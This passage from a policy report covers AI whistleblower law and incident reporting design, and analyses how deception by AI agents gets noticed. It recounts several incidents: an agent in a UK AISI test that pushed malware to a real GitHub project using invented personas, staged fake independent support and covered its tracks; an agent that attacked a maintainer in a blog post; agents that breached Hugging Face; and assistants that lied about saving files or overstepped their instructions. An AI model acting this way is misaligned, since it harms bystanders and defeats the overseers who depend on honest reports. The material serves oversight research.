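The interviews also show how common AI had become in the compounds. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound in Myanmar, told Reuters that he saw criminals use AI there (*ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Such testimony can lead to evidence that outsiders can check. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, and examined two sets of AI tools the scammers used. One, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services based on language models and covers more than 100 languages. The supplier of such a tool may serve many compounds, so identifying it could help investigators link scams that seem unrelated from the targets'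 point of view.

### Dangerous but legal

A worker who reports a scam compound is reporting an obvious crime. Suppose instead that an engineer at a model provider finds that a new model falsely reported running safety checks during testing, and that managers plan to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, ordinary whistleblower law may not cover the engineer's disclosure.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. Federal law protects whistleblowers only in particular areas, such as securities fraud, aviation and nuclear safety. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

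Confidentiality terms in employment contracts widen this gap because they usually cover nearly everything an engineer learns at work, including test results. A 2016 US law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Again, this doesn't protect an engineer who reports a model that is dangerous but legal.

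Non-disparagement terms go further because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat of losing them could still have kept people quiet.

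### The channels in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that build the most powerful models. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models in the EU, has had an online tool for whistleblowers since November 2025. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects them from retaliation and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would create a federal protection but is still a proposal.

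| Channel | Who may use it | What they may disclose | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | No retaliation; the right to sue, with legal fees for those who win |
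| EU tool and directive | People with a work-related link to the company, including contractors and former staff | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office; the directive also covers reports to employers and national authorities, and sometimes to the public | Anonymous reporting; no retaliation, and the employer must justify any penalty |
| Proposed US Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, which no contract could sign away |
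| Company policies | Mostly staff | Whatever the policy lists | A manager, a hotline or the board | The company's promise not to retaliate |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The engineer's model might qualify. But SB 53's whistleblower section probably doesn't protect the engineer if they work on the product and have no responsibility for risk.

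It would do even less for somebody at the company whose software cloned the voice of Ruth's grandson. That company probably hasn't trained such a large model, and thousands of separate $2,000 thefts aren't a single incident. An employee who thought the company was breaking consumer law would have to rely on the general whistleblower statute.

SB 53 narrows the gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that promises to run certain checks before a release and then skips them now commits a violation that covered employees can report.

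The AI Act has a similar effect because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation among them. The EU directive also protects people who had to break a confidentiality agreement to reveal a breach. However, national laws put the directive into effect, so an engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would probably get little help from the directive if fired.

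The proposed US Act would fill more of these gaps, because it covers serious dangers even where no law forbids them and applies regardless of the model's size. Employees could first complain to the Department of Labor, then go to court if the department took too long. They would still have to show that they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, which is hard when the concern is what a model might do later.

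Company policies are formally weaker than laws but can work faster. Someone inside the company can stop a release the same afternoon, while a regulator may need weeks to understand the complaint. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, which sets its safety commitments, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and it investigates itself. SB 53 therefore requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

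None of these channels pays a reward, although the fraud data contain better evidence for rewards than for protection. Copying the False Claims Act would be difficult. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a share of 15% to 30% would be at most $300,000, which could be less than the stock an engineer stands to lose. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a share would be worth far more. But a system based on fines can't reward someone for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

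It is too early to know how much people use these channels. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about reports from covered employees every year, starting in 2027, and the EU protection for reports under the AI Act is only four months old. A low count could mean either that there was little to report or that people were afraid to report it. Among tips about ordinary fraud, 46% came through web forms, 34% by email and 23% through telephone hotlines, according to ACFE. An online tool is therefore a sensible choice, provided that investigators can write back to an anonymous sender, as the AI Office's tool allows.

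### Leaks and false accusations

Critics of wider protection worry that it will encourage leaks. A report on a model's weaknesses could show criminals how to get past its safeguards, and a description of how a provider detects scam networks would help those networks. This is a good reason to be careful about protecting public disclosures, but a much weaker objection to SB 53 and the proposed US Act, which protect reports to officials and managers rather than internet posts. The EU directive does protect some public disclosures, mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

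Officials can leak too, or get hacked. An insider can reduce that risk by leaving the most sensitive material out of the first report and telling investigators which test results to request. Closing the official route wouldn't keep everything secret. Muzahir tried both law enforcement and the press, and gave his material to the one person who answered.

Some whistleblowers do have a grudge, which is the other common objection to protecting them. GoLaxy's leaker was apparently angry about pay, and 29% of the named employees in the fraud study had sued for wrongful dismissal. The researchers couldn't tell whether these employees had been fired for complaining or had complained because they were fired. But a resentful employee can still have genuine documents, and an investigator can check them without establishing the employee's motive.

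Dyck and colleagues also looked at whether large rewards invite baseless claims. They counted a shareholder suit as frivolous if it failed one of their filters, for example if a judge dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. By this measure, 37% of suits against healthcare companies were frivolous, compared with 58% elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring, but lawyers and shareholders bring these suits, so the figures don't directly measure how often employees make false accusations.

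Honest mistakes are likely to be more common at AI companies than malicious reports, because experts disagree about which models are dangerous. A rule that protects anyone with a reasonable belief will protect some people who turn out to be wrong. If it protected only those who were right, engineers would have to be certain before speaking, and few would be. A mistaken report made in confidence takes up some of the company's and an investigator's time, while a mistaken public accusation can do lasting damage, which is another reason to give people a confidential channel that works. The EU directive requires member states to set penalties for knowingly false reports.

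## AI agents that deceived people unprompted: who noticed

When an AI agent starts deceiving people without being told to, the staff who run it may not know, and so cannot report it, until an outsider complains or an alarm goes off. In July 2026 this happened to a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

### A warning on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network, giving them open internet access and switching off the model providers' filters against hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone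 nor told them not to.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a public software project for part of the test. The project, a network-scanning program called myNetwork, is on GitHub, where programmers publish code and propose changes to one another's work. The agent proposed a change that looked like a routine repair but contained malicious code.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had no connection to myNetwork. Reuters (2026) reported that after more than 20 internship rejections, he was looking for projects to help with so that he would have something to show employers. He spotted the hidden code and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent, which had proposed the change under an invented identity, replied from that account that the change was harmless. It also posted as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany whom it had invented,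 to support this claim and press the maintainer to accept the change.

Their replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code on an isolated system, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and concluded that he had been right. He also found a trap that the agent had left in another project by the same developer. The maintainer, who had created myNetwork, eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons".

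AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI later told GitHub, the maintainer and Demir what had happened, and published its report on 4 August without naming Demir or the project. Reuters identified both on 20 August.

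Demir must have posted his warning before AISI stopped the agent, because the agent replied to it. He posted it no later than an hour after the alarm, and probably earlier. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the whole episode lasted 34.5 hours, including the agent's attempts to cover its tracks.

### Who caught what

Published accounts disagree about who deserves credit. AISI reports that a human maintainer "caught and refused" the code, and separately mentions a member of the public who became suspicious. SC Media's headline credits the student. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, writes that the agent complained to the maintainer about an unfair warning, although the public warning came from Demir. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) correctly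 distinguishes the GitHub user who flagged the change from the developer who refused it.

The best account is from Reuters, whose reporters checked Demir's story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. Demir, a bystander, noticed the malicious code and reported it. The maintainer, who was the target, acted on the report. Logs from AISI, the operator, showed that an AI agent was responsible. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have accepted the change without Demir's warning, and Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer.

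Demir exposed the malicious change, and the network alarm independently started the investigation that exposed the agent. Who first uncovered the deception therefore depends on whether the term refers to the change or to the agent's role in it. If the alarm had failed, the GitHub page would have looked like the record of an ordinary hacker's unsuccessful attempt.

Demir told Reuters that he took his opponent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He saw what looked like two people disagreeing with him. Anyone could read the code, which contained the evidence of malice, but the evidence that an AI agent was responsible was in AISI's records. One summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to delay the supporting comment by a few minutes so that it would look like independent feedback.

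Because of the invented reviewer, a maintainer who only counted opinions would have found two in favour of the change and one against. Demir ran the code, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on whom he believed.

Testing the code was itself risky. According to the diagram that Willison reproduces, the agent briefly had access to the isolated system of an outsider who tried the code, presumably Demir. The isolation prevented harm, but a less careful bystander might have given the agent access to their own computer.

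GitHub also noticed some of the wider activity. According to SC Media, it suspended an account that an agent had used to create malicious projects, and the agent appealed. Like Demir's warning, the suspension shows that outsiders could recognise abuse, but not that they could tell an AI agent was responsible.

After the incident, AISI began looking for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. By the time iTnews published its article, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, containing nearly four million messages.

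### Two targets who went public first

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. After the project rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, of gatekeeping and prejudice. *Scheming in the wild* recounts that Shambaugh described the incident in his own post. The agent's owner later came forward and shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack.

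The post named Shambaugh, so he didn't need to detect anything hidden, but he couldn't establish from outside whether a person had ordered it. The owner's evidence helps but isn't decisive, because an owner who had ordered the attack would have good reason to share a harmless version of the instructions. *Scheming in the wild* looked into the case further and judged that malicious instructions were probably not the explanation.

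The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly deceived computers rather than people, but the case shows how long an operator can fail to recognise its own agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July 2026 with monitoring software that uses a language model to separate serious warnings from everyday noise. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them.

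OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began tracing it. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the intruders. Willison (2026) compiled this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from an OpenAI conference talk.

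| Case | Who noticed something wrong | Who identified an AI agent | Who found out whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork | Demir, a bystander | AISI, from its logs | AISI |
| matplotlib | Shambaugh, the target | Shambaugh, in his public account | The owner, who came forward |
| Hugging Face | The target's monitoring software | Hugging Face, from the pattern of activity | OpenAI, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure |

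Hugging Face could recognise a machine because it had thousands of actions to examine, while Demir had only a short argument on a web page. Neither could have identified the operator alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they combined it almost by accident, when one of them asked for help with something else.

Claude helped one outside investigator, Demir, confirm his suspicion. Another, Hugging Face, tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company finished the work with an open-weight model on its own computers.

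These cases, like other known ones, can't show who usually notices first, because an operator who catches an agent misbehaving can stop it and tell nobody.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Most agents work for one person at a time, and that person is often the only one who can notice a deception. Some of these users post about it. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane and two colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. They also counted related behaviour that fell short of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

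The search looked for posts containing an AI term, a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
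| Reports that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A post scored 2 if it made a claim without evidence, and 4 if the behaviour was unusual but an innocent explanation remained plausible. To score 5, a post needed clear evidence, usually a screenshot or transcript, and scheming or something like it had to be more plausible than an ordinary error. Scores of 7 and above were for behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert.

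Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify. Another 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. Only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and none scored 9. Most of the incidents were therefore minor or only partly documented, such as an assistant that pushed code to a live website after its user had forbidden it.

### How well the scoring matched human judgement

The researchers checked the scores against two human experts, who rated 52 posts. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

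kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure counts each disagreement as the square of the gap between two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models tested.

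This is good evidence that the model applied the scale sensibly, but it doesn't show that the model outperformed the experts. Their consensus was usually the average of their two scores, and an average is easier to agree with than one expert's score. The researchers also picked the best model using the same 52 posts, which makes its results look slightly better than they should.

A bigger problem is that the 52 posts were a deliberate mixture of clear examples and irrelevant posts, while genuine incidents were rare among the posts the model had to score. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in every 400 of the 183,420 screened reports, about 460 of the 895 incidents, or half, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should help, but checking a random sample of the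 895 by hand would show how many were mistakes.

Some genuine transcripts are also hard to interpret. A coding agent that wipes a whole drive when asked to clear a cache may have misunderstood the request. According to the paper, the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred, and many of the more serious losses in the collection could have been due to simple incompetence.

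### Why the count rose

The monthly count went from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The increase has two parts, since the number of incidents is the number of screened reports multiplied by the share that qualified:

first month: 31,159 × 0.21% ≈ 65

last month: 53,449 × 0.60% ≈ 319

Reports rose 1.7-fold, and the share that qualified almost tripled. General complaints about AI on X rose only 1.3-fold, so people talking more about AI can't fully explain the increase. A change in scoring is also an unlikely cause, because the same model scored every post by the same rules.

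AI systems may have become more inclined to scheme, but people were also using many more agents and giving them more access. OpenClaw, free software for running an agent, came out in November 2025, and several companies released stronger coding models over the winter. If three times as many people were running agents, incidents could have tripled even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before.

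The evidence may also have become clearer. A command log showing an agent deleting a file it was told to leave alone is much clearer than a screenshot of a chatbot giving an odd answer, so more posts would have met the threshold of 5 as people moved from chatbots to agents. Users may also have learned which screenshots get attention. The statistical tests in *Scheming in the wild* show that the rise was far too large to be chance, but they can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing that would require a count of how many tasks agents performed, which only the companies could supply.

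The same think tank now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, an ongoing, AISI-funded version of the project. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). June's total must therefore have been well below the 319 of February and March. Unless the Observatory changed how it counted cases in between, the number fell during the spring and then recovered.

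July also brought unusual publicity. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on the 16th and OpenAI made its own disclosure on the 21st, so people who had read about rogue agents may have been quicker to post about their own. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to discuss problems. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 by then, though that figure may also include the last months of 2025.

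### Users can post only what they notice

In one of July's cases, an OpenClaw agent trying to get its user into a full morning gym class removed another member from the waiting list without asking or telling the user. The user eventually found out, and apologies followed. The other member could have seen only that their place on the list was gone, which gives no reason to suspect an AI agent.

Users post about the deceptions they eventually detect. A user told a coding assistant to check that it had saved some files, and it confirmed twice that it had, but the data later disappeared. Grok, the chatbot built into X, spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's proposed edits to its online encyclopedia. In each case, something that should have existed turned out not to. If an agent invented a plausible figure in a report, nothing would be missing to alert a reader who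 didn't check it.

In at least six of the paper's examples, part of the evidence is an admission by the AI system. One agent admitted pretending for seven hours to be a more capable model. Such admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because chatbots often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. The romance-scam agents denied being AI because they were instructed to, and an assistant may confess just as readily when an angry user accuses it. Logs, such as one showing that no file was ever saved, are much better evidence.

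For a deception to be counted, someone must notice it and report it publicly. Developers often can't publish transcripts from work because of confidentiality rules, and less technical users may mistake a deception for a glitch. The people who post on X are disproportionately technology professionals and enthusiasts. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the count suggests, which seems right even if many of the 698 counted cases are false alarms.

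The size of the undercount depends on how many affected users noticed and how many of those posted usable evidence on X. To illustrate with invented rates, if half noticed and one in ten of those posted, 698 incidents would represent about 14,000; if one in 20 noticed and one in 100 of those posted, they would represent about 1.4 million.

### Incidents found in transcripts

Researchers who can read an agent's full record can spot deception without waiting for a user to notice it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue maintained by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared the other two anonymously.

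METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. Cases like these are the most likely to be missing from a collection of users' posts.

None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But the catalogue was bound to favour incidents that left evidence, because METR would have had little to catalogue if an agent had erased it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

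The catalogue can't show which company's agents misbehave most either. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share probably reflects how much detail it publishes. METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating.

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Many of these may be trivial or unrelated to deception, but the number is large enough that public collections probably contain only a small part of what the companies could study.

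### A much wider net on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues studied AI harms in general in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026). They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about AI harms. They sorted these into 12 categories, from premature use of AI at work to grief over the loss of an AI companion. Privacy and security breaches by agents were among the growing concerns.

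The number of posts doesn't measure the number of incidents, because Rowe and colleagues included anxieties as well as events. They describe the posts as partial and noisy traces rather than direct evidence of what happened. They also warn that Reddit overrepresents users who are young, male, American and highly educated.

They checked the filter by reading 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. The published scores imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts concerned AI harms. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection aren't about AI harms.

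The share of relevant posts the filter finds is also less certain than its 97% score suggests. That score comes from a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but in the full collection rejected posts outnumber kept ones by about nine to one. In the sample, one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If the same 2% of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 and found roughly 80% of all relevant posts. Because this estimate is based on a single missed post, the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

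A more serious gap for deception is that the filter excluded posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool, and complaints about "bots" that didn't refer to an AI capability. The search on X also required an AI term. These rules are sensible because nobody could sort through every online complaint about deception, but they leave out people who don't know that an AI system deceived them. Demir's warning said the code contained malware but didn't mention AI, so neither study would have counted it if he had posted it on X or Reddit.

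### Why news-based databases miss these cases

Incident databases that depend on the news over-represent dramatic cases. They can miss smaller ones, such as an assistant lying about saving a file, which may cause the user trouble but not be reported. *Scheming in the wild* found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in the paper.

In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) counted 109 newly added incidents of every kind. Some had happened much earlier, and were added because its editors were searching foreign-language news for cases they had missed. The X search found 319 incidents in one month of that period. Even if all 109 had involved scheming agents, they could have covered only about a third of that month's total.

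The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that uses AI to sort news articles into events. By the end of October 2026, it listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards, but in effect it counts news stories. The Observatory's 300-odd cases from July appear as one event in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Another entry, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combines the Hugging Face breach with separate incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

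| Collection | What has to happen before a case gets in |
|---|---|
| *Scheming in the wild* and the Observatory | A user notices, suspects the AI and posts evidence on X |
| Rowe and colleagues | A Reddit user writes at least 50 words that mention AI |
| METR | An evaluator or company finds the case in its records and shares it |
| OECD monitor | A news outlet publishes a story |

News-based entries can also repeat or add mistakes. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) credits Demir but says a British government lab developed the AI. The lab, AISI, was testing a model that Anthropic had built, so anyone relying on the entry would attribute the misbehaving model to the wrong developer.

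The delay also matters, even though legal duties to report serious incidents may also allow several days. The entry on Demir is dated 20 August, the day of the Reuters story and more than three weeks after AISI stopped the agent. The argument had been on GitHub since July, but until AISI disclosed the test, a reporter who found it would have seen only a student who spotted some malware and a maintainer who rejected it.

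## Designing a reporting channel that targets and bystanders can use

Demir posted his warning on the project's own page, where the maintainer would see it. The warning stopped the malicious code, but it didn't reach anyone who could find the agent's other targets or work out who was running it. He had no obvious place to report it to such people, and someone who receives a voice note faking their grandson's voice has none either. Airlines, hospitals and car regulators have collected reports of danger for decades, and some of what they learned applies to deception.

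### Seven choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The last column of the table, added for this report, applies each choice to reports from targets and bystanders.

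| Choice | Options | For targets and bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from incidents, or holding somebody accountable | Both, after stopping any deception still under way |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone, to one desk that passes cases on |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, because outsiders can't be expected to sort them |
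| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for the public, mandatory for companies |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with anonymity available |
| What follows | Sharing or publishing information, audits, regulatory action | Sharing at once, the rest if the case warrants it |

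The GitHub incident illustrates the four levels of danger. A model's tendency to invent people is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when somebody gives the model open internet access. Malicious code that a maintainer rejects is a near miss. If the maintainer accepts the code and it damages something, that is harm.

Near misses are far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Someone who hangs up on a scammer posing as their grandson has also had a near miss. A reporting channel that accepted reports only from people who had lost money would turn away most of the older Americans who now report fraud to the FTC.

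### Learning, accountability and obligation

Few reporting systems are built both for learning from incidents and for holding someone accountable for them, because the two aims call for different designs. A mechanic who expects a fine won't volunteer a mistake, so a system for learning has to guarantee that people won't be punished for what they report. A system for accountability needs evidence, names and an authority with the power to act. Wei and Heim suggest that anyone who wants both may have to build two systems.

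The conflict mostly concerns people who report their own mistakes. Ruth has done nothing wrong, so investigators can use her report against the scammer without discouraging other targets from reporting. An AI company whose own agent has deceived someone is in the mechanic's position, so its reports probably belong in a separate system. Neither aim covers what Ruth needs most, which is for someone to hold her payment. Her report therefore needs a faster response than a report of a bird hitting a plane usually does.

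In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple way to submit their own reports. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind misses too much on its own, because organisations seldom volunteer bad news, a legal duty covers only the incidents its drafters thought of, and nothing guarantees that members of the public will report what they see.

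New York's mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the mandate, because the voluntary system dealt with "sentinel events", a narrower class of very serious ones. But the gap is more than sixty to one, large enough that the mandate could still have had a real effect.

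Dixon and Frase also say New York's data led to new rules that helped cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers that small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Companies may also interpret a duty to report narrowly. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari (2023), as described by Wei and Heim, found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole. An AI company could have a similar loophole if it had to report only what its model did "on its own", because it could always argue that a user had asked for the behavior.

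### A confidential system for pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the model other industries most often try to copy. Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews in the United States can use it to report something that went wrong, or a hazard that hasn't caused trouble yet. The system is deliberately run by NASA, which has no power to punish an airline or a pilot, rather than by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines.

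NASA removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use them in enforcement, so an honest pilot has little to lose by reporting. NASA also sends regular feedback about the hazards it finds, which shows people that someone reads their reports. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year, and has provided safety information that no other source contained.

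Copying the aviation system's design doesn't guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it didn't work. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start. Some of its other voluntary schemes rely on trade unions, which AI companies mostly lack. AI companies also compete fiercely and don't like to share technical details.

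The success of NASA's reporting system for pilots is weak evidence that a similar channel would work for the public. Pilots are insiders who know what normal operations look like and fear losing their licences, whereas members of the public usually have no relevant training and no licence to lose. NASA's feedback to people who report and its separation from the regulator may be worth copying, but members of the public don't need immunity.

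### What outsiders add

Reznek and colleagues (2015), also cited by Wei and Heim, studied who helped identify new incidents in an emergency department. Doctors and nurses contributed most, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped. This is the most direct evidence from another industry that outsiders notice things professionals miss, though it is modest because risk managers are hardly outsiders.

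A second report about a known incident can be useful too. In the FAA's records of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. About half of their reports would therefore have looked like duplicates to staff looking only for new cases.

The closest existing model for Ruth is probably the complaints portal of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, where anyone can report a problem with a vehicle, tyre or child's car seat. Dixon and Frase explain that the agency uses these complaints to detect defects, open investigations and start recalls. A driver can report that the brakes failed without knowing why, and the agency can order a manufacturer to act.

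Complaints about cars are much easier to group than reports of deception, though. Every car has a make and model, so fifty complaints about the same brakes soon end up together, but a scammer can give each target a different name and story.

### What the law gives an outsider in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Act's main duty to report incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, exam marking or credit scoring. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

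This duty formally began to apply in August 2026. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and lifts to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, so the duty to report probably has little effect before then. Even then, it wouldn't help Ruth much, because an ordinary voice-cloning tool isn't on the high-risk list.

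Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. That duty has not been postponed, but it gives outsiders no way to report.

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account but doesn't have to investigate each one. A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and Ruth knows that somebody tried to rob her but not whether they broke the Act.

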